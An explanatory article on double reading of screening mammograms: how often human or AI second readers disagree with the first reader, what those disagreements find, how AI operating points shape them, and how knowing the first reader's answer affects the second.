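# How often an AI second reader should disagree with the human it checks

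## How double reading works and what counts as a disagreement

In double reading, two trained people examine the same medical screening image, and each decides whether it shows signs of disease. It is best established in breast screening, where programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two or three years. The first reader judges the image, the second reader judges it again as a check, and arbitration settles the case if they differ. England screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). That is 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women, so on average a reader looks at more than a hundred other mammograms for every one that leads to a cancer diagnosis.

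Some programmes now use software for one of the two readings. *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* (Rough, 2026) reported that BreastScreen NSW, the programme in New South Wales, Australia, would replace one of its two radiologists with software for every woman's first screening mammogram. A programme has little control over how often two radiologists disagree, but much more over how often the software disagrees with a radiologist, because someone has to set the level of suspicion at which the software flags an image. Where to set it depends on the downsides of a disagreement and what it reveals, and therefore on how double reading works.

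### One mammogram, from first read to follow-up

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammogram. If the images are too unclear to judge, she comes back for new ones. Otherwise the first reader compares them with any earlier mammograms the unit holds and records an opinion, which is essentially either nothing further or recall for more tests. The second reader then does the same. *Breast screening* (2024), the English programme's guidance on image reading, makes this second read mandatory and asks every reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year. The reporting software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, which is called blinded reading, but not every unit uses this option.

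If both readers pass the images, the woman gets a normal result and her next invitation three years later. If both would recall her, she usually goes straight to an assessment clinic. If only one would, the case goes to arbitration. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 2012 and 2014, 13 of 46 English centres left this decision to a third reader and 33 left it to a group of two or more.

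Clinic staff give recalled women further mammograms, a breast examination and an ultrasound scan before making any diagnosis. They take a biopsy only if a concern remains, usually by drawing out small samples of tissue with a needle. Public Health Wales' *Breast Test Wales Annual Statistical Report 2023-24* (2026) reports that the Welsh programme screened 133,339 women that year and recalled 4,816 of them. About half of those recalled, 2,351, had a needle biopsy, and 41 needed an open surgical one. The programme found 1,303 cancers, so nearly three in four of the recalled women did not have the disease.

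Women with a normal or benign result at the clinic return to routine screening, and those with cancer go on to treatment. In exceptional cases the result is inconclusive, and the woman returns to the clinic in a year, according to *Breast screening care pathway* (2025), England's official flowchart.

It takes longer to find out whether the readers were right to pass a woman. Some of the women they passed will notice a lump, see a doctor and learn that they have cancer before their next invitation is due. Cancers found this way are called interval cancers, and they are the main evidence of what a programme may have missed.

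### The measures

Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, followed 401,682 women at 22 English centres where two readers had judged every mammogram blinded. Adding together their figures for first and later screening visits gives this table of final decisions, after any arbitration:

| | Cancer found at this screen or before the next | No such cancer | Total |
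|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 3,539 | 12,440 | 15,979 |
| Not recalled | 813 | 384,890 | 385,703 |
| Total | 4,352 | 397,330 | 401,682 |

(The table puts every interval cancer in the "not recalled" row. That is a slight simplification, since a few arise in women whom a clinic has examined and cleared.)

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalled, here 3,539 of 4,352 (81.3%). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it did not recall, 384,890 of 397,330 (96.9%). The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom it recalled, 4.0%, and the cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found by screening per 1,000 women screened, 8.8. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who had cancer, 3,539 of 15,979 (22.1%).

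Cancer is so rare in this population that a change of one percentage point in specificity changes the result for nearly 4,000 women, which is more than the total number of cancers that screening found.

Sensitivity is the least reliable of the five, because it depends on how long one waits and what one counts as a miss. Quinn and colleagues also recorded 2,504 cancers that were found at the women's next screen. Counting those as misses too lowers sensitivity from 81.3% to 51.6%, even though the readers did nothing differently. Some of those tumours were surely visible at the first screen, while others had not yet formed. The recall rate doesn't have this problem, and a programme knows it within weeks.

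### Two directions of disagreement

A disagreement, or discordance, is a case in which one reader would recall the woman and the other would not. The second reader can add a recall by flagging an image that the first reader passed, or oppose one by passing an image that the first reader flagged. Second readers in the English data added 6,366 recalls and opposed 7,896.

A programme can limit disagreements to one kind by choosing which screens the second reader sees. According to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*, a second reader who sees only the normal screens tends to raise the recall rate, and one who sees only the abnormal screens tends to lower it. *Improving ACRs* describes rereading only the abnormal screens as more realistic for Canada, where resources are short.

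Mistakes in the two directions have different consequences. A mistaken addition takes some of the arbitrator's time and, if the arbitrator upholds it, leads to a clinic visit and perhaps a needle biopsy for a healthy woman. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast screening, counts the medical expense and discomfort as harms, and adds that women may be less willing to attend later rounds after a false alarm. But the clinic normally discovers the mistake soon afterwards.

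When one reader wrongly opposes recall and that opinion prevails, a woman with cancer goes home with a normal result even though the other reader had seen something. Nobody finds out until the tumour becomes apparent. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) found that interval cancers in Norway had a median diameter of 19 mm, against 13 mm for those caught by screening, and that 39.5% had reached the lymph nodes, against 22.1%. This gap gives some idea of the harm a delayed diagnosis can do, but delay does not explain all of it, since fast-growing tumours are the most likely to surface between screens.

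How many false alarms one cancer is worth is a value judgment, but the trade-off between them is partly factual, and it differs depending on whether recalls are cut or added. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of Dutch radiologists who flagged 2.26% of mammograms, estimated that flagging one percentage point fewer would miss 0.65 more cancers per 1,000 women, while flagging up to one point more would find only 0.29 more. That is about one more cancer missed for every 15 recalls cut, and one more found for every 34 added. The Netherlands recalls very few women to begin with, so cutting recalls should miss fewer cancers in a programme that recalls more freely.

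Arbitration exists because of this tension. If a programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, every addition would lead to a recall and oppositions would have no effect. The evidence review for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) notes that such a rule necessarily harms specificity, and presents arbitration and consensus as the remedy. It is less clear how well the remedy works. In the review's accuracy estimates, for 1,000 women of whom seven have cancer, double reading finds six cancers instead of five and produces 40 false alarms instead of 50. But in its separate comparison of recall outcomes, double reading raises false alarms from 5,540 to 5,983 per 100,000 mammograms. The evidence for the extra cancer found is stronger than the evidence for fewer false alarms. The review rates the certainty of both false-alarm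 estimates as low, and the accuracy studies date from the era of X-ray film.

### Two readers can agree and both be wrong

An arbitrator sees only the cases sent to them. A cancer that both readers mark as normal produces no disagreement, so it never reaches the arbitrator. *Breast screening* states that the arbitrator "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading" and can only reduce unnecessary recalls.

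Among the women Quinn and colleagues followed who were diagnosed with cancer by the end of their next screen, both readers had cleared 2,925, while they had disagreed about only 680. Both readers also wanted to recall 9,416 women in whom no cancer appeared.

Not all 2,925 should count as reading errors, because many came to light only at the next screen, which also made sensitivity hard to pin down. Norway's interval cancers are a narrower test. In 735 of 911 cases, both radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal. Earlier research cited by Martiniussen and colleagues found that reviewers who know the outcome can see the tumour in only 20–25% of interval cancers when they go back to the images. So readers could probably have detected only a minority of the cancers that both radiologists missed.

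A low disagreement rate is poor evidence that a second reader is a good checker. A second reader that exactly copied the first reader's habits would never disagree, and would miss every cancer the first reader missed.

### What programmes send to arbitration

Double reading with arbitration is standard in Europe, while single reading is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Australian programmes also use two readers and an arbiter. An AI second reader would therefore be an extra check in an American clinic, but in a European one it would usually replace a human reader. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports American recall rates of about 10–12% per round, while organised European programmes generally aim for 3–7%, though the two systems differ in many ways besides the number of readers.

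Arbitration rules vary among the programmes that use double reading. English units set their own policy. All the centres that Cooper and colleagues studied arbitrated disagreements, and some also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall, in order to lower a high recall rate. In Sweden, each radiologist records a positive or a negative, and one positive is enough to trigger a consensus discussion, according to *VAI-B*, a paper on a Swedish platform for testing AI on mammograms. Cooper and colleagues also cite some Dutch mammograms that were double read without arbitration of disagreements.

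In Norway, a case can go to a consensus meeting even when the two radiologists agree. Each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and a score of 2 or more from either one sends the case to the meeting. Of 487,118 women screened, 50,022 (10.3%) went to consensus, but only 35,818 (7.4% of all women) were disagreements. In the other 14,204 cases, both radiologists had given a score of 2 or more, and the meeting dismissed 3,234 of them. An English unit that arbitrated only disagreements could have the same disagreement rate as Norway and report an arbitration rate almost a third lower than Norway's consensus rate.

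What counts as a disagreement also varies by country. In Norway, a score of 2 means "probably benign", so a 1 from one radiologist and a 2 from the other count as discordant, while a 2 and a 5 do not. An English reader with the same faint doubt might pass the image as normal.

The share of cases that a meeting recalls is also hard to compare. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, reviewed a Northern Irish unit that discussed only disagreements. Its meetings recalled 312 of 815 women, or 38%. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, in *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?*, audited a unit in Bath that recalled 212 of 395, or 54%. Bath's share may be higher because its meetings also covered agreed recalls and the unit sees women with symptoms, rather than because its panel was more cautious.

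### What an AI reader produces

An AI reader gives each mammogram a score for how suspicious it looks. To turn that score into a decision, the programme or the manufacturer must choose an operating point, the score above which the AI's reading counts as "recall". If a mammogram scores 62 on a scale from 0 to 100, the AI's reading is "recall" with an operating point of 60 but "no recall" with an operating point of 70.

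Many systems also mark the regions that raised the score. In PRAIM, a large German study, radiologists saw these marks only when the AI rated an examination suspicious and they had already read it as normal, according to the investigators' account in AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*. The investigators call this feature a safety net, and it can only add recalls. The AI also tagged the examinations it rated as normal, which radiologists read in 39 seconds on average, compared with 67 for the rest.

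Australian programmes have replaced the second reader with software. The ANZCTR, Australia and New Zealand's register of clinical trials, lists a study in which a system named BRAIx scores every mammogram in place of the second radiologist. The first radiologist does not see the score, and another radiologist arbitrates if needed. BreastScreen SA is randomly assigning women to two radiologists or to one radiologist and software, with a third specialist resolving disagreements. New South Wales uses a commercial product, Lunit Insight MMG, in a version that does not learn while in use. BreastScreen NSW's *New machine reading technology* (2024) states that at least one radiologist will still read every woman's images.

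As of July 2026, the European Commission's guidelines suggest using AI to support two human readers and suggest against using a single reader with AI support. Both suggestions are based on evidence of very low certainty.

When an AI is the second reader and a single human is the first, an added recall, or AI-only flag, is a case that the AI would recall and the human would not. An opposed recall is a case that the human would recall but that the AI scores below the operating point. Raising the operating point reduces the number of added recalls and increases the number of opposed ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Two programmes could run the same software and have the same overall rate of disagreement, even though the AI mostly adds recalls in one and mostly opposes them in the other.

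## How often human readers disagree and what their disagreements find

The natural comparison for an AI second reader is the human reader it would replace. In the large breast screening programmes that have published full counts, two human readers disagree about roughly 3 to 8 women in every 100. Most of these women are healthy, but those with cancer account for a substantial share of the cancers that screening finds, from under a tenth in one London audit to nearly a third in an Oslo trial.

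### Norway, the Netherlands and England

The Norwegian figures are the most complete, because Martiniussen and colleagues counted disagreements in both directions and followed each one to its outcome. Of the 35,818 disagreements, 27,008 were dismissed at consensus meetings. The other 8,810 women were recalled, and 697 of them had cancer, or one for every 51 disagreements. Those 697 cancers were 23% of the 3,024 that screening found, and each had been scored as normal by one of the two radiologists.

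The yield was low, at one cancer in 51 disagreements, partly because a score of 2 out of 5 was enough to start a disagreement. The meetings cost far less than a clinic visit and dismissed three-quarters of the cases, though a few of the dismissed women were later found to have cancer. About one in 13 women recalled after a disagreement had cancer, compared with about one in five of those the meeting recalled after both radiologists had given a positive score.

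The second reader's effect is simpler to test in the Dutch region that Coolen, Voogd and colleagues studied in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), because it had no arbitration. The programme recalled any woman whom either radiologist wanted to recall. In 99,013 blinded double readings, the first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader added 612 recalls, of which 82 found cancer and 530 were false alarms. This raised the number of cancers found by 13%. Most of the 612 women needed only further imaging at the clinic, and 190 had a biopsy.

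A third opinion found a few more cancers. Dutch radiographers, who take the images, also note whether they would recall the woman. A supervising radiologist looked again at the mammograms that both radiologists had passed but the radiographer would have recalled, and recalled 22 women, six of whom had cancer. The numbers are tiny, but they show that another check can find some of the cancers that two readers both miss.

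England uses arbitration, which substantially lowers the recall rate. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) used a year of routine data on 805,206 women from 33 English centres. The first reader wanted to recall 38,295 of them (4.76%). The second reader added 11,562, which would have raised the recall rate to 6.19%. Arbitration then brought it down to 4.08%, lower than if the first reader had worked alone.

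The arbitrators therefore did more than reject recalls that the second reader had added. They turned down 16,994 recalls, but the second reader had added only 11,562, so at least 5,432 of the rejected recalls must have been ones the first reader wanted. Not all of these were disagreements, because Cooper and colleagues found that some English centres also arbitrated cases that both readers would have recalled.

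Screening found 7,055 cancers in these women, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had flagged. Compared with the first reader alone, the full process recalled 5,432 fewer women and found up to 627 more cancers. The true gain may be somewhat smaller, because the 7,055 would not include any cancer that the first reader flagged but an arbitrator dismissed, and single reading would have caught it.

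| Series | Disagreements counted | Share of women screened | Cancers found among them | Disagreements per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Martiniussen and colleagues | 35,818 (both directions) | 7.4% | 697 (23.0% of all found) | 51 |
| England, *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* | 11,562 (additions only) | 1.4% | 627 (8.9%) | 18 |
| Netherlands, Coolen and colleagues | 612 (additions only) | 0.6% | 82 (11.7%) | 7 |

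The English and Dutch rows leave out every case in which the first reader flagged a woman whom the second would have passed, so they understate total disagreement and shouldn't be compared directly with Norway's 7.4%. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) gives a better figure for England: the two readers' recommendations differed for 41,264 of 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, or 3.5%. The later English figures from Quinn and colleagues come to 3.6%.

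The Dutch and English comparisons with single reading share a weakness, because the "single reader" in both knew that a colleague would read the same mammogram. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently if they were reading alone. If they would take more care, the second reader contributes less than the comparisons suggest. They might also recall more women to be on the safe side, in which case the comparisons underestimate how many women single reading would recall.

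### Why the rates differ

Norway's readers disagree about twice as often as England's, but the scoring scale alone could account for much of the gap, so the difference doesn't show that they are half as reliable. An English reader might pass a mammogram that a Norwegian reader would score 2 on Norway's five-point scale. Ireland also uses five categories, but there the lowest two both count as normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*. A 1 from one reader and a 2 from the other would therefore count as agreement in Ireland, while in Norway it would lead to a consensus discussion.

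Raising the threshold in this way can miss cancers, however. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023) examined 175 cancers that double reading of ordinary mammograms had found in Oslo. In 52 of these cases, one of the two radiologists had missed the cancer. The other radiologist had given a score of 4 or 5 in only six of the 52, and the remaining 46 cancers were found because of a score of 2 or 3. If the programme had ignored these low scores, it would have had far fewer disagreements to discuss, but it would have sent some of these women home without further tests.

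The recall rate also limits how often two readers can disagree. If each recalls 4% of women, they can disagree about at most 8%, and only if they never recall the same woman. Readers who recall more women can disagree more often. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite false-alarm rates of 3.3% per screening round in the United Kingdom and 9.3% in the United States, so the same software would probably disagree with human readers at very different rates in the two countries, even if it performed identically in both.

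More recalls do not guarantee that the disagreements will find more cancers, though. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* analysed 28,636 mammograms from a Barcelona programme. Coolen and colleagues, summarising this and a related Spanish paper, report recall rates of 4.6–4.8%, with cancer in fewer than one in ten recalled women. Detection was 4.2–4.8 cancers per 1,000 with one reader and 4.6–5.2 with two, which the Spanish researchers judged comparable. Coolen and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result partly to the Spanish programme's use of arbitration and partly to its smaller numbers. The second explanation deserves some weight, because a few extra cancers per 10,000 women, though worth finding, are hard to distinguish from chance in a series of that size.

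Recall rates also depend heavily on whether a woman has been screened before. At a first screen, readers have no earlier mammogram to show that an odd-looking patch has been unchanged for years. Norwegian recall rates were 7.0% at first screens and 2.3% at later ones, though cancer rates were much closer, at 6.8 and 5.9 per 1,000. About one in ten women recalled after a first screen had cancer, compared with about one in four after a later screen.

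We would therefore expect more disagreements at first screens, and more of them to be about women without cancer. But the share of detected cancers that one of the two radiologists had missed was lower at first screens than at later ones, 20.0% against 25.2%. Cancers at a first screen may be more obvious because no earlier screen has found the easy ones, but Martiniussen and colleagues note that tumour sizes in Norway have been similar in the two groups, and they leave the question open.

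First screens made up 38% of the Norwegian data, 21% of the Barcelona data and only 10% of the Dutch data. New South Wales chose first screens as the place to replace a radiologist with software, so a disagreement rate measured on women with earlier images would be a poor guide to the rate it should expect.

Norwegian readers may also disagree more because they have less practice. The Dutch radiologists each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year and English readers must read 5,000, whereas the median in Norway was 2,992. None of these studies separates the effect of experience from that of the scale or the recall rate, so we can't tell how much of Norway's extra disagreement comes from each.

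### Oversights and close calls

When two readers disagree about a real cancer, the tumour may have been so faint that either answer was reasonable, or one reader may have overlooked it. A second reader is more valuable when the first overlooked the tumour, because a fresh look can correct an oversight, while on a borderline case it mostly adds another guess.

The Oslo trial has the best evidence on how often readers disagree. Four radiologists independently read each of 24,301 women's examinations. Two used ordinary mammograms, one of them with older detection software, and two also had tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of thin X-ray slices through the breast. Screening found cancer in 230 women. For 130 of them, at least one of the four radiologists had scored the examination as normal.

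More than six years later, four radiologists reviewed these images, mixed with images of cancers that had surfaced between screenings and some healthy cases. Of the cancers that both techniques had revealed, 50 had been caught by only one of the two mammogram readers. The reviewers judged 44 of these "actionable", meaning that the other reader should have caught them. For tomosynthesis, they judged 39 of 41 actionable. Hindsight inflates such figures, since most of the images in the review contained cancer and the reviewers had all the information when they made the final classification. Even so, a proportion of nearly nine in ten suggests that most of the cancers the two readers disagreed on were visible to an attentive reader.

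Reading times support this in some cases. The trial recorded 28 tumours that only tomosynthesis revealed and only one of the two readers caught. Each had a spiky outline or distorted the surrounding tissue. In 13 of the 28 cases, the radiologist who missed the tumour had spent less time on the examination than radiologists typically spent on a healthy woman's.

English audits have found similar cancers. In *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*, Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013) reviewed 670 cancers from a London service and found that the readers had disagreed about 57 of them (8.5%). The most common sign was a spiculated mass, a dense spot with lines radiating from it, which is a classic sign of breast cancer. The tumours were mostly small, with 85% of the abnormalities measuring 15 mm or less, so they were not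 easy to see despite their familiar shape.

A mammogram's position in the batch does not seem to explain much of why one reader misses what another sees. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues designed their trial to test whether fatigue causes these oversights. English readers work through mammograms in batches, typically of about 35. If attention flags towards the end of a batch, two readers who use the same order will both be at their worst on the same women. The trial randomly assigned some batches to be read in opposite orders, so that a fresh reader could catch what a tired one missed, which was expected to produce more disagreements and more cancers found. Readers disagreed about 3.43% of women when they used opposite orders and 3.48% when they used the same one, and the detection rates were 0.88% and 0.87%.

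### Whether the extra cancers matter

There are good reasons to doubt that all cancers are equally worth finding, although counting them gives each the same weight. In the English cohort, 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader had flagged were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the rest. The invasive cancers in this group were smaller (14.2 mm on average, against 16.7 mm), had spread to fewer lymph nodes and tended to be of lower grade, meaning their cells looked less abnormal under the microscope.

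Norway shows the same pattern:

| Screen-detected cancers in Norway | One radiologist flagged it | Both flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| DCIS | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Median diameter, invasive cancers | 11 mm | 14 mm |
| Spread to lymph nodes, invasive cancers | 16.4% | 23.6% |
| Lowest grade, invasive cancers | 38.0% | 28.9% |
| Highest grade, invasive cancers | 13.1% | 23.9% |

In the Dutch series, 59.0% of the invasive cancers that the second reader added were of the lowest grade, compared with 39.8% of those the first reader found. The other characteristics did not clearly differ, but with only 82 additional cancers, only a large difference would have been detectable. Batohi and colleagues saw no difference in tumour type in London, where the numbers were even smaller.

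The worry is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime. She has surgery and perhaps radiotherapy for no benefit. AuntMinnie's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening* reports that the CO-OPS researchers, who produced the English figures, called a higher ratio of DCIS "potentially undesirable" for this reason. Coolen and colleagues raise the same concern about some of the small invasive cancers. If this concern is right, one cancer per 51 disagreements overstates the benefit of the Norwegian meetings.

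Dangerous cancers caught early, as screening intends, are also small and have usually not spread. Size and lymph node status therefore don't show whether the second reader is finding harmless tumours or catching harmful ones early. Grade is better evidence, provided that it changes little as a tumour grows. Judged by grade, the cancers found through disagreements do appear to grow more slowly on average.

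But many of the individual cases are serious. Of the 82 cancers that the Dutch second readers added, 61 were invasive. Of those 61, 11 had reached the lymph nodes and 25 were of middle or high grade. *Review of the characteristics of screen detected cancers following discordant recall* (Pillai, Khan and colleagues, 2021) examined 104 cancers on which readers at a service in the English Midlands had disagreed. Seventy per cent were invasive, and 11 of the 104 women had cancer in their lymph nodes. Norwegian women who were cleared after their radiologists disagreed also went on to have more interval cancers than women whom both radiologists had passed, which suggests that readers don't disagree only over harmless findings.

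A rough calculation shows how much overdiagnosis could matter. If every DCIS and every invasive cancer of the lowest grade in Norway were harmless, which is far too pessimistic an assumption, 371 of the 697 cancers that came from disagreements (53%) would not have been worth finding. That would leave one cancer worth finding for every 110 disagreements instead of every 51. The same assumption would exclude 934 of the 2,327 cancers that both radiologists flagged (40%). The objection is therefore reasonable, but it applies mostly to breast screening in general and only modestly to second readers in particular.

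To settle this, researchers would have to follow women whose mammograms had one reader and women whose mammograms had two, and count the advanced cancers and deaths in each group. Coolen and colleagues could not compare even interval cancers this way, because every woman in their series had two readers. Until someone makes that comparison, it seems fair to discount the extra cancers somewhat, but wrong to dismiss them.

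### CT scans and other imaging

The idea of a second reader predates breast screening. In the late 1940s, researchers evaluating mass chest X-rays for tuberculosis compared four types of film and found that results varied more between readers than between film types. They recommended that at least two people read every film independently. Geijer and Geijer (2018) recount this history in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* and review 46 studies of double reading outside screening. The rates of significant discrepancy they report range from 0.4% to 22% and vary too much to average.

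A mammogram reader in a screening programme answers one question about a person who is probably healthy, while the report on an injured patient's CT scan may describe a dozen findings. Two radiologists can disagree about one of those findings, such as a cracked rib, without changing the patient's treatment. In one of the reviewed studies, a second radiologist of similar standing disagreed with 30% of reports on 512 abdominal and pelvic scans of trauma patients, but patient care changed in only 2.3%.

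Who does the second reading matters at least as much, and disagreement is more common when the second reader is a specialist and the first is not. Crone, VanZant and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams*, compared community radiologists' reports on 301 trauma examinations with those of emergency radiologists at the major hospital that received the patients. Yee (2018), in *Second image interpretations change patient management*, reports a meta-analysis by Rosenkrantz and colleagues that pooled 12,676 second readings from 29 studies. In *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management*, a specialist in head and neck imaging reread the scans of patients with head and neck cancer. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 urgent CT and MRI scans that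 trainees reported overnight and consultants then checked.

| Source | Images | Second reader | Disagreed | Affected care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geijer and Geijer | CT of abdominal and pelvic injuries | Equal | 30% | 2.3% |
| Geijer and Geijer | Abdominal and pelvic CT in cancer patients | Equal | 17% (major only) | 3% |
| *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* | Urgent CT and MRI | Consultant checking a trainee | 14.5% | 5.6% |
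| Crone and colleagues | Mostly CT, after injury | Emergency specialist | 24.9% | 8.6% |
| Yee | Mixed, 29 studies | Often a specialist | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* | Head and neck cancer scans | Specialist | 56% (cancer stage changed) | 38% |

These specialists were usually right when their readings could be checked. In the meta-analysis, the second reading was accurate in 90.5% of the cases where the two differed. In the head and neck study, pathology confirmed the specialist's opinion in 93% of the patients who had surgery.

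Hospitals often ask for a second reading when a patient is sick enough to be transferred or has a complicated cancer, and these patients' scans are harder to read, so the high rates do not mean that a third of all radiology reports are wrong. Geijer and Geijer add that in many of these studies the specialist's opinion was also the standard for deciding who was right, which inflates the apparent error rate. Disagreements can be very rare when specialists reread more ordinary images. In one study of 1,081 emergency head CTs, specialist neuroradiologists found four clinically significant errors, or 0.4%, and the researchers concluded that the second reading was inefficient.

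Disagreement rates fall in a narrower range when the second reader is the first reader's equal and the work is more routine. Geijer and Geijer list rates of 4.4% across 11,094 general examinations, 3.8% for emergency scans that radiologists read remotely, 2.7% for a mix of CT, MRI and ultrasound, and 2% for brain and spine imaging within a single institution. They suggest that having a specialist read the image first might be more efficient than having two generalists read it. The same reasoning applies to any second reader who is much better than the first. Such a reader will disagree often and usefully, but mostly because of the first reader's shortcomings, and a programme might do better to change the order of the readers or replace one of them.

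Radiologists miss many lung nodules, the small spots that lung cancer screening looks for, even when two of them read the same scan. Geijer and Geijer describe a study of low-dose chest CT, the scan used in lung screening, in nine patients with a total of 457 nodules. A single radiologist found 54% of the nodules, and two together found 67%. A single radiologist using computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software that marks suspicious spots, found 79%, but with more false positives. In another study, of 20 CT scans, one reader found 50%, two found 63%, and one reader with software found 76–85%.

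Even before the current AI systems, software found more lung nodules as a second reader than a radiologist did. Counting nodules is a generous measure, though, because most are not cancer and neither result shows how many of the extra ones mattered to the patient. The samples were also very small, at nine patients and 20 scans, and did not come from screening programmes.

The rate at which pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue on slides, disagree varies even more widely. *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* cites discrepancies of 7–66% when an expert gives a second opinion on pathology, including some changes from benign to malignant or the reverse. This range mainly reflects which slides people send to experts. But the discrepancies do show that a biopsy result, which screening studies use to decide which reader was right, is also a person's reading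 of an image.

### Peer review

Hospitals also have radiologists check each other's work for quality control, and in these checks they disagree much less often. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a widely used scheme called RADPEER, in which a radiologist who is comparing a new scan with an earlier one of the same area scores the earlier report.

*Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* covers 29,044 such reviews. The reviewers recorded a discrepancy in 0.69% and a clinically significant one in 0.42%. Three-quarters of the disagreements were missed diagnoses. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes an abdominal imaging department where random review of nearly 1,700 cases found 44 minor discrepancies and no major ones. Yet radiologists in the same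 department easily supplied a year's worth of diagnostic errors for discussion at a regular conference.

External reviewers report far more errors than internal reviewers. *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports significant errors in 3.5% of examinations, up to ten times the rate from internal review. Rates for individual radiologists ranged from under 1% to over 7%. The external figure fits better with other evidence, such as Brady's estimate in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) that 3–5% of everyday radiology reports contain an error or discrepancy.

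Internal reviewers are trained radiologists, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the eightfold gap. They score colleagues they work with, often in passing while reading another scan, and the patient's treatment seldom depends on the score. When readers in a screening programme disagree with a colleague, they know someone will look at the case again before the woman gets her result.

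## What happens when the second reader knows the first answer

Peer reviewers know their colleague's conclusion before they score the report, and they seldom record an error. Many second readers in screening also know the first answer. In the English data that Cooper and colleagues analysed, the reporting software let the second reader see the first reader's opinion for about two-thirds of women. If second readers tend to repeat what they see, their agreement is weaker evidence that the first reader was right.

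Two readings are independent if neither reader's decision influences the other's. When two readers agree, both may be correct. They may also share a blind spot, so that both miss the same kind of tumour or treat the same harmless shadow as suspicious. Or the second reader may have adopted the first reader's answer out of deference. A programme's records look the same in all three cases. Hiding the first answer from the second reader prevents deference but not shared blind spots.

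The English data give an idea of how often blinded readers miss the same cancers. Among the 382,490 women whose second reader was blinded, 4,123 had a cancer found at screening or within the next three years. The first readers caught 74% of these and the second readers 78%. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 230 of the same cancers. In fact, 768 were found only after screening. Arbitrators or clinics had wrongly cleared a few of these women and, as with Norway's interval cancers, readers could probably have detected only a minority of the other tumours. But deference can't explain the shared misses, because the second readers didn't know what the first had decided.

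### Human second readers

Cooper and colleagues trace the concern about deference among radiologists to a 1967 monograph by Smith, who used the term "alliterative error" for a radiologist reading a colleague's conclusion and repeating it. Their study tested for this error in the screening of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. Fourteen centres blinded the second reader, 23 did not, and six did some of each. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded and 33.0% if not. When the first reader passed her, blinding made no difference. Among women at their first screen, for example, the second reader wanted to recall about 2.3% of those the first reader had passed, whether blinded or not.

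English second readers therefore seem to have deferred to recalls but not to passes, perhaps because a recall is unusual and alarming, while readers expect nearly every mammogram to be passed. Some of the difference may instead come from readers who learned that a colleague had seen something, looked again and found it. But if second looks had often revealed real tumours, the unblinded readers would probably have found more cancers, and they did not.

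Blinding was also associated with slightly better results for the programme. After arbitration, the recall rate was 3.96% with blinding and 4.16% without, and the positive predictive value was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. A plausible explanation is that in England two votes for recall usually send a woman straight to the clinic, so a second reader who defers to the first reader's recall removes the arbitrator's chance to stop it. The effect on cancer detection is unclear. Detection was 8.8 per 1,000 women with blinding and 8.6 without, and the adjusted estimate is compatible with a small loss as well as a gain.

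These differences are weaker evidence than they look, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), and they couldn't have been copying a decision nobody had made yet. That is a relative difference of about 5%, the same as in final recalls. Their recalls were also more accurate, with cancer in 15.8% of the women they flagged, against 14.5%. The centres that use blinding may simply have better readers, or different women. Cooper and colleagues allowed for differences between centres and readers and still found fewer recalls with blinding, including at the six centres that used both methods. They also suggest that first readers might behave differently when they know a colleague will see their answer. But the study was observational, and most of the apparent benefit was already present in the first readers' decisions.

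The evidence that second readers defer to first readers is stronger. Second readers at the blinded centres agreed with first readers less, even though those first readers flagged fewer women and were right more often, which should have led to more agreement.

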